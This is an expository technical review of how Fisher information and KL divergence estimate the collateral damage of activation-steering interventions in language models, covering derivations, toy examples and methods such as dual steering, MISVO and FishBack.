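# Fisher Information as a Predictor of Collateral Damage from Activation Interventions

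## Activation interventions, collateral damage and the Fisher formula

An activation intervention changes the numbers a language model computes internally while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use these interventions to make a model more truthful, to reduce toxic or flattering answers, or to alter the tone of its text. An intervention takes far less computation than retraining, and an operator can switch it off at any time. Its main drawback is that a change aimed at one behaviour often harms other behaviours.

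Fisher information measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to the values that determine it. For a language model, it gives a short formula for how far a small change in the activations moves the model's predictions. The formula needs no benchmark questions or labelled answers, so it might let a developer predict the harm of an intervention before running any tests. This would work only if the formula is accurate at the strengths people use and a shift in predictions corresponds to a loss of ability.

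### From activations to predictions

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough for exact calculation, and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters.

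After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, one per token, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by 3, all the probabilities stay where they were.

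Suppose a developer intervenes after layer 10 of a 32-layer model. The activation there is a vector h, which the remaining 22 layers, the unembedding and the softmax turn into a probability distribution p. The developer chooses a vector v and replaces h with h + v, which changes the distribution to p′. The Fisher formula estimates the distance between p and p′.

### Adding, removing and rescaling

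The most common intervention adds v = αs to the residual stream, where s is a fixed steering vector and α is the steering strength. Developers usually obtain s from contrasting examples. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference in activations across pairs of texts, where one text shows the behaviour and the other does not. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar calculation for "persona vectors", which represent personality traits, and notes that a negative α suppresses the trait.

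A second method removes a direction. If r is a vector of length one, then rᵀh is the amount of r in the activation h, and the change v = −(rᵀh)r removes exactly that amount. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that this method can only remove a direction entirely, not strengthen it or weaken it partially.

Rescaling multiplies the activation of a single neuron in a layer's feed-forward block by a factor c. Before rescaling, the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation, which depends on the text, and w is its fixed vector of output weights. Rescaling changes that contribution by v = (c − 1)a·w. Setting c to zero switches the neuron off.

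All of these methods therefore change the residual stream by some vector v, so one formula can cover them all. They differ in how v varies from token to token. Removal and rescaling do little at tokens where the direction or neuron is inactive. Fixed steering adds the same v at every token where the developer applies it, including tokens unrelated to the target behaviour.

### Collateral damage

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards various styles and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model answered 66.1% of the questions correctly in the control condition. Steering it to be humorous lowered accuracy to 32.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering it towards an "educational" style lowered accuracy to 24.7% with one of the methods. The paper attributes the losses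 mainly to the way steering alters activations, and less to the styles themselves, based partly on a comparison with ordinary prompting. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model showed a similar but milder pattern.

Such losses generally grow with the strength of the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) averages eleven measures of side effects into one score and plots it against how clearly the target concept appears in the text. On two Gemma models from Google, methods with an adjustable strength generally caused more side effects as the concept became clearer, and no activation method beat plain prompting on both side effects and clarity. Damage also spreads across many behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour from a list of 67 at increasing strengths, records how each of the others responds, and collects the slopes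 in a matrix.

"Collateral damage" here means an unintended loss of behaviour or capability unrelated to the target. Nguyen and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They treat each concept as a direction in activation space and define collateral damage as the average squared change along the non-target directions. This measures change inside the model, which later layers may amplify or cancel before it reaches the output. The Fisher formula, by contrast, takes the later layers into account.

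### KL divergence

A benchmark measures damage directly, but each one covers a narrow set of skills and takes time to run. KL divergence offers a more general measure of change. It compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the intervention:

KL(p‖p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the old probabilities. The result is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

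KL(p‖p′) and KL(p′‖p) usually differ. This report puts the original distribution first, while *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the steered distribution first. For very small changes the choice makes no difference, since both orders have the same quadratic approximation.

KL divergence also counts both intended and unintended changes. A vector that makes a model write in the past tense has to change the probabilities of past-tense verbs, and this adds to the KL. Researchers therefore often compute an off-target KL, restricted to tokens or prompts that the intervention should not affect. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) drops the tokens that express the target concept, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compares those. Other studies define off-target KL differently, so the values are not comparable across studies.

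### Deriving the quadratic estimate

Measuring KL divergence requires running the altered model for every candidate vector and strength, whereas the quadratic estimate needs only derivatives of the unaltered model. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, and Wang and colleagues both give full derivations.

It helps to start from an exact expression. Let A(z) stand for log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that the softmax formula becomes log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z). If an intervention changes the logits from z to z + δ, substituting into the definition of KL divergence gives

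KL(p‖p′) = A(z + δ) − A(z) − pᵀδ

When δ = 0, the right-hand side and its slope are both zero. The derivative of A with respect to the logits is the probability vector, so the slope at δ is p′ − p, which is zero when δ = 0. We can also see this without differentiating A. KL divergence is never negative, so its value of zero at δ = 0 is a minimum, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The Taylor expansion of KL divergence around δ = 0 therefore begins with the quadratic term.

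The quadratic term depends on how the slope changes, which means differentiating the probabilities with respect to the logits. Raising the logit of token j by a small amount raises pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers every other pᵢ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. In matrix form these rates are

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the softmax Fisher matrix, and for a small logit change the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ.

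It remains to express δ in terms of the activation change v. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation: each entry gives the rate at which one logit moves as one entry of h moves. For small v, the logit change is approximately Jv. Substituting this for δ gives

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

G is called the pullback Fisher matrix because the Jacobian "pulls back" the curvature at the output to an earlier layer. It has one row and one column for each entry of the residual stream. Both p and J depend on the text, so G does too, and a vector that is harmless in one context may do damage in another. For a steering vector s at strength α, the estimate becomes ½α²sᵀGs, so doubling the strength quadruples the predicted divergence.

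*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Fisher information matrix is the curvature of KL divergence with respect to whatever parameters control a distribution. In neural network training those parameters are normally the weights, but here they are the activations at one layer. Notation varies between papers. For example, Wang and colleagues end their Jacobian at the final residual-stream vector and include the unembedding matrix in the Fisher matrix, which leaves the product G unchanged.

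Computing G takes a lot of computation in a large model, since the full Jacobian J has one row per vocabulary token. Estimating the collateral damage from a single vector v takes much less. Shafran and Geva use automatic differentiation to obtain Jv directly, without building J, and then need only the original probabilities.

### The estimate as a variance

Writing out δᵀFδ term by term gives

δᵀFδ = Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ)²

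This is the average of the squared logit change minus the square of the average change, both weighted by the original probabilities, so it is the variance of the logit change. The quadratic estimate is half this variance, an identity that Entesari and colleagues state for steering just before the unembedding. Shafran and Geva use the standard deviation and call it the "capacity" of a direction.

The variance form makes it easier to see which interventions have high predicted damage. A change that raises every logit equally has zero variance and therefore zero predicted damage, which is correct because it leaves the softmax output unchanged. The predicted damage is large when a change raises the logit of one likely token and lowers that of another, and it is close to zero when a change affects only tokens with almost no probability, even if their logits shift a lot.

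The formula also explains why the length of a steering vector is a poor guide to its effect. In most contexts a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, so an activation change produces much variance only if it shifts those tokens' logits by different amounts. Most directions do this only weakly, so two vectors of equal length can have very different estimated collateral damage. A method that limits only the length of v does not account for this difference.

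### What the approximation drops

The estimate omits two kinds of terms. The first kind comes from the softmax, because A(z + δ) has third-order and higher terms in δ and the derivation keeps terms only up to second order. The second kind comes from the layers between the intervention and the output. Attention, normalisation and the neurons' activation functions make the logits a nonlinear function of h, whereas Jv is a linear extrapolation from the starting point.

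The curvature of the later layers does not affect the quadratic term. In the full second derivative of KL divergence with respect to h, that curvature is multiplied by the slope of KL divergence in the logits, which is zero at the starting point, so G is the exact second derivative there. Dangel and colleagues call the same matrix product the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix and describe it as what remains of a second derivative when one neglects the curvature of the inner function. For most losses, neglecting that curvature causes an error at second order, but for KL divergence measured from the original prediction, the error starts only at third order.

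The terms the formula omits depend on the layer. An intervention immediately before the unembedding passes through a linear map, so Jv is the exact logit change and the formula omits only the higher-order softmax terms. For an intervention at an early layer, it also omits the nonlinear effects of every later layer. The size of v at which the omitted terms matter depends on the model and the context, and error bounds exist for particular settings.

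The formula is also difficult to apply to generated text, because it describes one prediction in a fixed text. Shafran and Geva extend it to later positions by using the Jacobian from h to the logits at each of those positions, while holding the tokens in between fixed. But when a steered model writes freely, it may choose different tokens, which changes the text that its later predictions are based on. Entesari and colleagues show that the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over texts the steered model produces. A small change early in an answer can therefore have later effects that the single-position estimate leaves out.

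### A worked example with two tokens

In a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the tokens' logits, and the curvature with respect to that gap is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If an intervention shifts the gap by δ, where a positive δ favours the likelier token, the estimate is ½ × 0.09 × δ².

| Shift in logit gap | New probability of the likely token | Quadratic estimate | KL, original to changed | KL, changed to original |
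|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.142 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.845 | 0.0113 | 0.0129 | 0.0146 |
| +0.5 | 0.937 | 0.0113 | 0.0099 | 0.0086 |
| +4 | 0.998 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

For shifts of half a unit, the estimate is within about 15% of the true KL divergence, taken in the usual order. It is too low when the shift works against the likely token and too high when the shift favours it. For shifts of four units, the estimate is half the true value in the first case and more than twice the true value in the second.

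The estimate is quadratic in δ, so a steering vector and its negative get the same predicted damage, even though one may do far more harm. For example, if a token has probability 0.9, pushing that probability up soon stops having much effect because it has little room to rise, while pushing it down can overturn the prediction.

Adding higher-order terms to the expansion improves the estimate for small shifts, where it was already good, but can make it worse for large ones. In this example, the next term is −0.012δ³. Including it reduces the error to about 1% for the half-unit shifts, but for a shift of +4 it gives a total of −0.05, which is impossible because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

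The same arithmetic applies to a single rare token against all the others. If a token has a probability of one in a million and an intervention raises its logit by 10, the formula gives an estimate of 0.00005 nats. The true divergence is about 0.022 nats, more than 400 times as large, because the token's probability has risen to roughly 2%. The formula weights each token by its original probability, so its estimate stays close to zero even when an intervention makes a previously negligible token plausible. If an unwanted word had a 2% chance of appearing at every step, the defect would be noticeable in a long text.

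### From activation change to lost capability

Predicting collateral damage with the Fisher formula involves four stages: the activation change, the estimated KL divergence, the measured KL divergence, and the measured capability. An experiment can support one of the three links between these stages without testing the other two.

Shafran and Geva tested whether the formula predicts the size of the KL divergence by computing the estimate, applying the intervention and comparing the two. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 64 random directions and 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and found that predicted and observed values stayed close. Since the estimate grows with the square of the strength, this range of strengths alone makes the predictions for any one direction vary by a factor of about 180,000. Predictions can agree well overall on such a scale and still have errors as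 large as those in the two-token example, which would matter to anyone setting a limit on acceptable damage.

A developer choosing between two steering vectors only needs to know which does less damage. A Fisher estimate that was always half the true value would still rank every pair correctly. The estimate can also get the order wrong. In the two-token case, the estimated divergence is 0.41 for a shift of −3 and 0.72 for a shift of +4, but the true divergences are 0.77 and 0.30, so choosing the lower estimate gives the more damaging shift. Wang and colleagues also treat the accuracy of the KL value and the accuracy of the chosen direction as separate matters, with a separate argument for each.

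Fair rankings also require the candidates to achieve the same intended effect. Otherwise the weakest vector tends to rank best because all its effects are small, including the collateral damage. Wang and colleagues adjust each method until it brings the target concept to the same probability, then compare the off-target KL.

**Does KL divergence track lost capability?** Even a perfect prediction of KL divergence would not determine the change in benchmark accuracy, because KL divergence measures changes in probabilities and accuracy depends on which answer the model chooses. Suppose the two tokens are the options in a multiple-choice question and the likely one is correct. Moving its probability from 0.9 to 0.998 produces a divergence of 0.30 but does not change the answer. If the options begin at 0.51 and 0.49, swapping the probabilities produces a divergence of 0.0008 and makes the answer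 wrong. Averaging over many questions will reduce some of this mismatch, but the relation between divergence and accuracy depends on how many of the model's answers were close calls before the intervention.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change improved or worsened performance. A small change can lower the loss on a known correct answer as well as raise it, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that steering at low strength sometimes improved measures unrelated to the target. Such improvements add to the KL divergence just as declines do, so a developer who rejected every vector above some KL limit would discard some harmless or even useful ones.

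## Steering at the last layer: dual steering and MISVO

The Fisher formula is easiest to apply just before the unembedding, where the only error in the quadratic estimate comes from the softmax. The Jacobian there is the unembedding matrix U, which has one row uᵢ for each token, so G = UᵀFU. Two methods from 2026 work at this layer. Dual steering uses Fisher information to choose the direction of a change, while MISVO uses it as a penalty when searching for answers that score well on a reward.

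### Dual coordinates

The last activation h determines the next-token distribution. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe the same distribution with a second vector, the probability-weighted mean of the unembedding vectors:

φ(h) = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

They call φ the dual coordinate of h. If a model assigns probability 1 to "father" as the next word, φ is the unembedding vector of "father". If it assigns probability 1/2 each to "father" and "mother", φ lies halfway between their two vectors. When h changes by a small v, φ changes by approximately Gv, because G is also the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's probabilities.

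The midpoint between two contexts depends on which coordinates are averaged. Park and colleagues tested this on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, with the images playing the role of tokens. When they averaged the activations for the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image of a black-and-white dog became much more probable than under either caption. Averaging the dual coordinates instead gave a mixture of the two original distributions, with black dogs and white dogs both still likely. Ordinary steering follows a straight line through activation space, so it can pass through predictions that don't occur at either end.

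### Changing a concept at the least cost in KL

Dual steering starts from a linear probe, a vector β for which βᵀh predicts whether the output will show a concept, such as female rather than male words. Ordinary steering, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to h. Dual steering adds the multiple to the dual coordinate φ(h) instead, then looks for the activation with the new dual coordinate.

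The reason comes from a minimisation problem. Suppose the developer wants to bring the probe's reading to some value c with the smallest possible KL(p‖p′). The slope of this divergence with respect to the new activation h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, the slope cannot have any component along the plane βᵀh′ = c, since moving that way would reduce the divergence further. The slope must therefore be a multiple of β, which gives

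φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ

for some number t. This result is exact for changes of any size. For small changes it reduces to v = tG⁻¹β, the direction with the lowest quadratic estimate for a given change in the probe's reading. Euclidean steering gives the shortest v for the same change in reading.

A toy example with three tokens shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 69%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 30%. Let their unembedding vectors be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the probe for the female concept is β = (2, 0).

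| "Mother" as a share of "father" plus "mother" | Probability of "friend", Euclidean | Probability of "friend", dual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (start) | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 64% | 30% |
| 99% | 26% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 3.5% | 30% |

Euclidean steering lowers the logit of "father" and raises that of "mother" by the same amount. Midway, both words are fairly unlikely, and "friend" gains the probability they lost. At high strengths, "mother" has nearly all the probability. Dual steering changes only the first entry of φ. The second entry is the probability of "friend", so that probability stays at 30%.

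Park and colleagues prove a more general version. They pair words that differ only in the concept, merge each pair into one item, and leave unpaired words such as "friend" as they are. The probabilities of the resulting items form the off-target distribution. The proof assumes that the probe predicts the concept correctly everywhere on the plane and that the concept splits every pair in the same proportion. The total KL on the plane is then a fixed amount for the concept plus the off-target KL, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target part.

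The method takes many small steps, solving Gv = β and then recomputing G at each one, so it uses the quadratic estimate only over short distances. The equation can have no solution when the model is very confident. For example, if all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", G has no weight in the direction that separates "father" from "mother", and no v solves the equation. Park and colleagues add 0.005 to each diagonal entry of G, which guarantees a solution. In directions where G is close to zero, the added term dominates and the step follows β itself. This tends to spread the probability over more words, after which G again carries information about the concept.

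Gemma-3-4B, the language model in their tests, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but the method needs only the 20,000 most likely at each step. Leaving out the rest caused an error of zero to four decimal places. At the start of a steering path, keeping just the top 20 tokens caused an error of 0.012, compared with about 0.2 for the whole matrix. Very few tokens therefore determine most of G.

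### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

For Gemma, Park and colleagues steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and English words towards French. They assembled more than 300 word pairs and drew contexts from 10,000 passages of web text, keeping only contexts where the top three predictions all belonged to one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. Each probe was the difference in means between the two groups of contexts. They computed it from activations in one version and from dual coordinates in the other. For MetaCLIP-2, they changed the colours and shapes of objects in synthetic pictures, and swapped objects such as carrots and broccoli in photographs.

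They measured off-target change in three ways:

- the total probability on the word pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence from the original off-target distribution to the steered one
- the change in the ranking of off-target items, computed from the reciprocals of their ranks and weighted by their original probabilities.

Park and colleagues plot each measure against the target concept's probability, up to 0.9999, but don't tabulate the values. Both methods reached the target, and dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better on all three measures. In one example, Gemma was completing a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to the unrelated word "to". In another example, Euclidean steering of MetaCLIP-2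 from cats to dogs made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result partway through.

Euclidean steering sometimes did well too, mostly with probes computed from activations. This happens when nearly all the probability is already on paired words, so little can shift to other words, although even then the rankings could change substantially. The assumption about the probe also partly failed, because at the same probe reading, activations from dual steering usually showed the concept less strongly than natural text did. This should not bias the comparison much, because the plots match the two methods on the concept's probability, not on the probe's reading.

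These tests are good evidence that Fisher information can be used to pick the less damaging direction, at least for a single prediction at the last layer. But "damage" here means a change in the off-target distribution, which is close to what dual steering minimises by design. Park and colleagues did not test the steered model on text generation or benchmarks.

### Steering towards a reward with MISVO

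Entesari and colleagues don't start from a concept. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), takes a prompt and a reward, such as the score from a preference model or the share of unit tests that a program passes. It then searches for steering vectors that raise the reward for that prompt. A response of T tokens has T steering vectors v₁, …, v_T, one for each position. The objective is

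expected reward − λ · ½ Σₜ vₜᵀḠₜvₜ

where Ḡₜ is the pullback Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over responses from the original model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all the steering vectors to zero and sample K responses. Keep their activations for computing the penalty later.
2. Score each response and subtract the average score of the other K − 1.
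3. At each position, move vₜ in the direction that makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.
4. In the same update, subtract a multiple of λḠₜvₜ, which shrinks vₜ most in the directions that affect the predictions most.
5. Sample K new responses with the updated vectors and return to step 2, for N rounds in total. Output the best response from any round.

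The program can compute the penalty without building Ḡₜ. It multiplies vₜ by U to get the logit changes, subtracts their probability-weighted mean, weights the result by the probabilities, and multiplies by Uᵀ.

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with two other methods, giving each method the same number of responses. Best-of-N samples responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), which Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, adds random noise to the last activations and shifts the centre of the noise towards samples with high rewards. AISP also has a KL penalty, but it compares distributions of noise vectors rather than distributions over tokens. The penalty equals the squared length of the shift divided by twice the noise variance, so it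 is Euclidean.

The preference test used 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and a small preference model supplied the reward. The coding test used 120 problems from MBPP+, and the reward was the percentage of unit tests passed. The two smaller models generated 256 responses per prompt, and the two larger ones generated 1,024. The table gives averages over three runs. For MBPP+, it reports the better of two AISP settings.

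| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP | Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP | Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+ | Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues count six wins out of seven for MISVO, but one of these is a tie with Best-of-N, on MBPP+ with Llama. The other two gains on MBPP+ are about as large as the variation between runs. On LFM2.5-1.2B, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB of memory, while Best-of-N took 24 seconds and used 3.7 GB. Best-of-N could therefore have drawn about twice as many responses in the same time.

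Two further scores measure text quality. Diversity falls when a response repeats phrases of two to four tokens, and coherence is the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. On SHP, MISVO's diversity was between 0.716 and 0.735, slightly above Best-of-N for every model, and its coherence was within 0.02 of Best-of-N. On MBPP+, its diversity was equal to Best-of-N's or up to 0.025 lower, and its coherence was about the same except on LFM2.5-1.2B, where it was 0.075 higher.

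These results are little evidence about collateral damage, because the reported reward is that of the best of several hundred responses, and most of the others could get worse without affecting it. The average reward within each round is more informative. For LFM2.5-1.2B on SHP, this average rose over the rounds under MISVO but fell in later rounds under AISP, which would fit AISP steering too hard.

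### The Fisher penalty against a Euclidean one

For 100 SHP prompts on LFM2.5-1.2B, Entesari and colleagues also measured the KL divergence directly and tried other penalties within the same algorithm. They computed the divergence at each position in responses generated by the original model, with the steered distribution as the first argument, and summed the results.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering vectors | Summed KL (nats) |
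|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | n/a | n/a |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by about 70% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. The reward rose slightly, but this means little because rewards varied by about three points from prompt to prompt.

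The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is harder to interpret because the vectors barely moved under that penalty, which kept both the KL divergence and the reward low. A weaker Euclidean penalty would have allowed longer vectors and perhaps a higher reward. KL divided by the squared length of the vectors is about 0.0004 for both MISVO and the Euclidean version. This is only a rough check, because KL may not grow with the square of the length over such a range. These results don't show that the Fisher penalty found less damaging directions than a Euclidean penalty would at equal reward. Testing that would require running each method with a range of penalty weights.

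AISP's vectors were almost eight times as long as MISVO's. If KL depended only on vector length, AISP's KL would have been about 60 times as large as MISVO's, but it was only about six times as large. This supports the point that a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect.

AISP and MISVO had similar quality scores despite the sixfold difference in KL. On the full set of SHP prompts with the same model, AISP had a diversity of 0.726 and a coherence of 0.663, against 0.719 and 0.654 for MISVO. The extra divergence may have been harmless, or the scores may be too crude to reflect the harm, since neither would detect a false statement in fluent prose.

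### What limits the error at one token

Entesari and colleagues do not report the quadratic estimate next to the measured KL, so their experiments don't show how accurate it was. They do prove limits on its error. Let δ = Uv be the logit change, and suppose the intervention brings it in gradually, from a fraction τ = 0 to τ = 1. At each point the model has some intermediate distribution, and δ has some variance under it. The exact divergence, with the steered distribution first, is

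KL(p′‖p) = ∫₀¹ τ · Var_τ(δ) dτ

When the original distribution comes first, the weight is 1 − τ instead of τ. The quadratic estimate is exact if the variance stays at its starting value. It is too high when the variance shrinks and too low when the variance grows, which explains why it erred in both directions in the two-token example.

Entesari and colleagues conclude that the true KL and the estimate are both at most ½‖δ‖², because the variance of δ never exceeds its squared length ‖δ‖² and the weights add up to one half. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the softmax Fisher matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most one half, where earlier work usually assumed a bound of one. With this tighter bound, the same argument halves the limit to ¼‖δ‖².

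In the two-token example, a shift of four units in the logit gap has a squared length of at least 8, so the limit is 2 nats, not far above the largest true value of 1.58. With a full vocabulary, the limit is too loose to predict anything. If a change moved each of Gemma's 262,000 logits by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the quadratic estimate would be about half a nat at most, while the limit would be around 65,000 nats. The limit gives every token's logit change equal weight, even when the token has almost no probability, so it is effectively another measure of length.

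The estimate and the true KL also differ by at most ‖δ‖³. Since both lie between zero and ¼‖δ‖², they can never differ by more than ¼‖δ‖². The cubic limit is therefore stricter only when ‖δ‖ is below ¼, and it is much stricter when ‖δ‖ is very small.

### KL over a whole response

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over responses the steered model generates. This is because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

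The averaging is the difficult part because steering changes the text that later predictions depend on. Kanai and colleagues found that AISP changed the most likely token at about 10% of positions in early rounds, and at more positions later on. If each token had an independent 10% chance of changing, only about 12% of responses would still match the original after 20 tokens. Once a response diverges, the steering vectors would act on text that the original model did not write.

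No one can compute the average exactly, because there are infinitely many possible texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that the usual method, averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses, is very noisy and can give a negative result. The paper recommends sampling the texts but computing the KL at each position exactly, over the whole vocabulary. This gives the right answer on average and never has higher variance than the usual method. Entesari and colleagues also compute the KL at each position exactly, but on texts from the original model. Their figure of 47.5 nats therefore leaves out any extra divergence that arises once the steered model's text differs from the original model's.

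The same issue affects the penalty. Changing vₜ directly affects the KL at position t, and indirectly affects it at later positions through the choice of token. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that common training code for language models accounts for only the direct effect. MISVO deliberately leaves out the indirect effect because estimating it from samples adds a lot of noise. It also computes Ḡₜ once, from the original model, and doesn't update it as the vectors grow.

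Entesari and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in the gradient, the slope that the algorithm uses to update vₜ. With B as the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector and V as the vocabulary size, the error is at most

B³ · (3‖vₜ‖² + √V · ‖vₜ‖ · Σ_{s<t} ‖vₛ‖ + Σ_{s>t} ‖vₛ‖²)

The term 3‖vₜ‖² covers the change in the Fisher matrix at position t. The sum over earlier positions covers the change in the text already generated, and the sum over later positions covers the missing indirect effect. Doubling all the steering vectors quadruples the limit but doubles the penalty's gradient, so the relative error can grow in proportion to steering strength.

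Response length matters even more. If all the vectors are equally large, the limit at the last token of a 512-token response from a model with Gemma's vocabulary is about 87,000 times the limit for a one-token response. This is a worst case, and real errors are probably far smaller. But for long responses, the theory guarantees accuracy only for very small vectors, and it doesn't cover how errors build up over many rounds of optimisation.

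One experiment suggests that the penalty's usefulness may not come from its accuracy. On LFM2.5-1.2B, Entesari and colleagues replaced the fixed Fisher matrices with versions that follow the steered model more closely. The reward was 9.26 with the fixed matrices, 9.06 when the matrices used text from the steered model, and 8.92 when they also used the steered probabilities. A direct KL penalty gave 8.35. These figures come from a single run, so the differences between the Fisher versions could be due to chance. The direct penalty also ended with a higher measured KL than the Fisher penalty, even though it was meant to reduce KL. The paper does not identify the cause. Sampling noise is a plausible explanation, in which case the fixed matrices work well partly because they stay constant.

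## FishBack: steering at intermediate layers of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

Developers usually steer in the middle of a network, where many layers separate the change from the output. Park and colleagues tested dual steering only at the last layer and left earlier layers to future work. Wang and colleagues' FishBack works at any layer because it uses the full pullback Fisher matrix G, which includes the effect of the later layers. At the last layer, FishBack's direction is the same as that of a small dual steering step.

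### The least disruptive direction

Let q be the vector of rates at which the concept reading changes as each entry of the activation changes. A small change v then moves the reading by qᵀv. The developer fixes that amount at some value ρ and looks for the v with the smallest quadratic estimate:

minimise ½vᵀGv, subject to qᵀv = ρ

The slope of the estimate is Gv and, as in the derivation of dual steering, it must be a multiple of q at the minimum. So v is proportional to G⁻¹q, and the constraint fixes its length:

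v = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose the activation has two entries, G is a diagonal matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal, and q = (1, 1). Both entries affect the concept equally, but the output is nine times as sensitive to the first. For a concept change of 0.2, pushing along q gives v = (0.1, 0.1) and an estimated KL of 0.050 nats. The formula gives v = (0.02, 0.18) and an estimated KL of 0.018 nats. The second vector is 28% longer, but its estimated KL is 64% lower because 90% of the concept change comes from the entry that affects the output less.

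The general comparison depends on the eigenvalues of G, which measure how sensitive the output is along each of the matrix's principal directions. Pushing along q costs more than the optimum by a factor of

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / ‖q‖⁴

This factor equals 1 when q lies along a single principal direction. Its maximum is (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. In the example, κ is 9 and the factor is at its maximum of 2.78.

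On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues measured values of κ between 49 million and 95 million, so the maximum factor is above 10 million, but the measured gains are between 1.3 and 2.5. The maximum applies only if q is split equally between the most and the least sensitive directions, and the working method also departs from the formula in several ways. A high κ shows that G is far from Euclidean, but it is a poor guide to how much a developer would gain by using G.

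### When least total change is also least off-target change

The formula minimises the total KL divergence, which includes the intended change. Wang and colleagues prove that it also minimises off-target KL, to second order, if the distribution is separable. Separability is the condition from dual steering that the concept splits every word pair in the same proportion.

For example, suppose a model gives "run" 45%, "runs" 5%, "make" 27%, "makes" 3% and "the" 20%. Both verbs are split nine to one, so the distribution is separable. Its total KL divides into two parts:

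total KL = (probability of the pairs) × (KL of the concept) + (off-target KL)

Here the pairs hold 80% of the probability. Moving the concept from 10% to 50% produces a KL of 0.368 nats within the pairs, which contributes 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.294 nats to the total. Every method that reaches 50% and keeps the distribution separable adds this same amount, so these methods can differ only in the off-target part of the KL.

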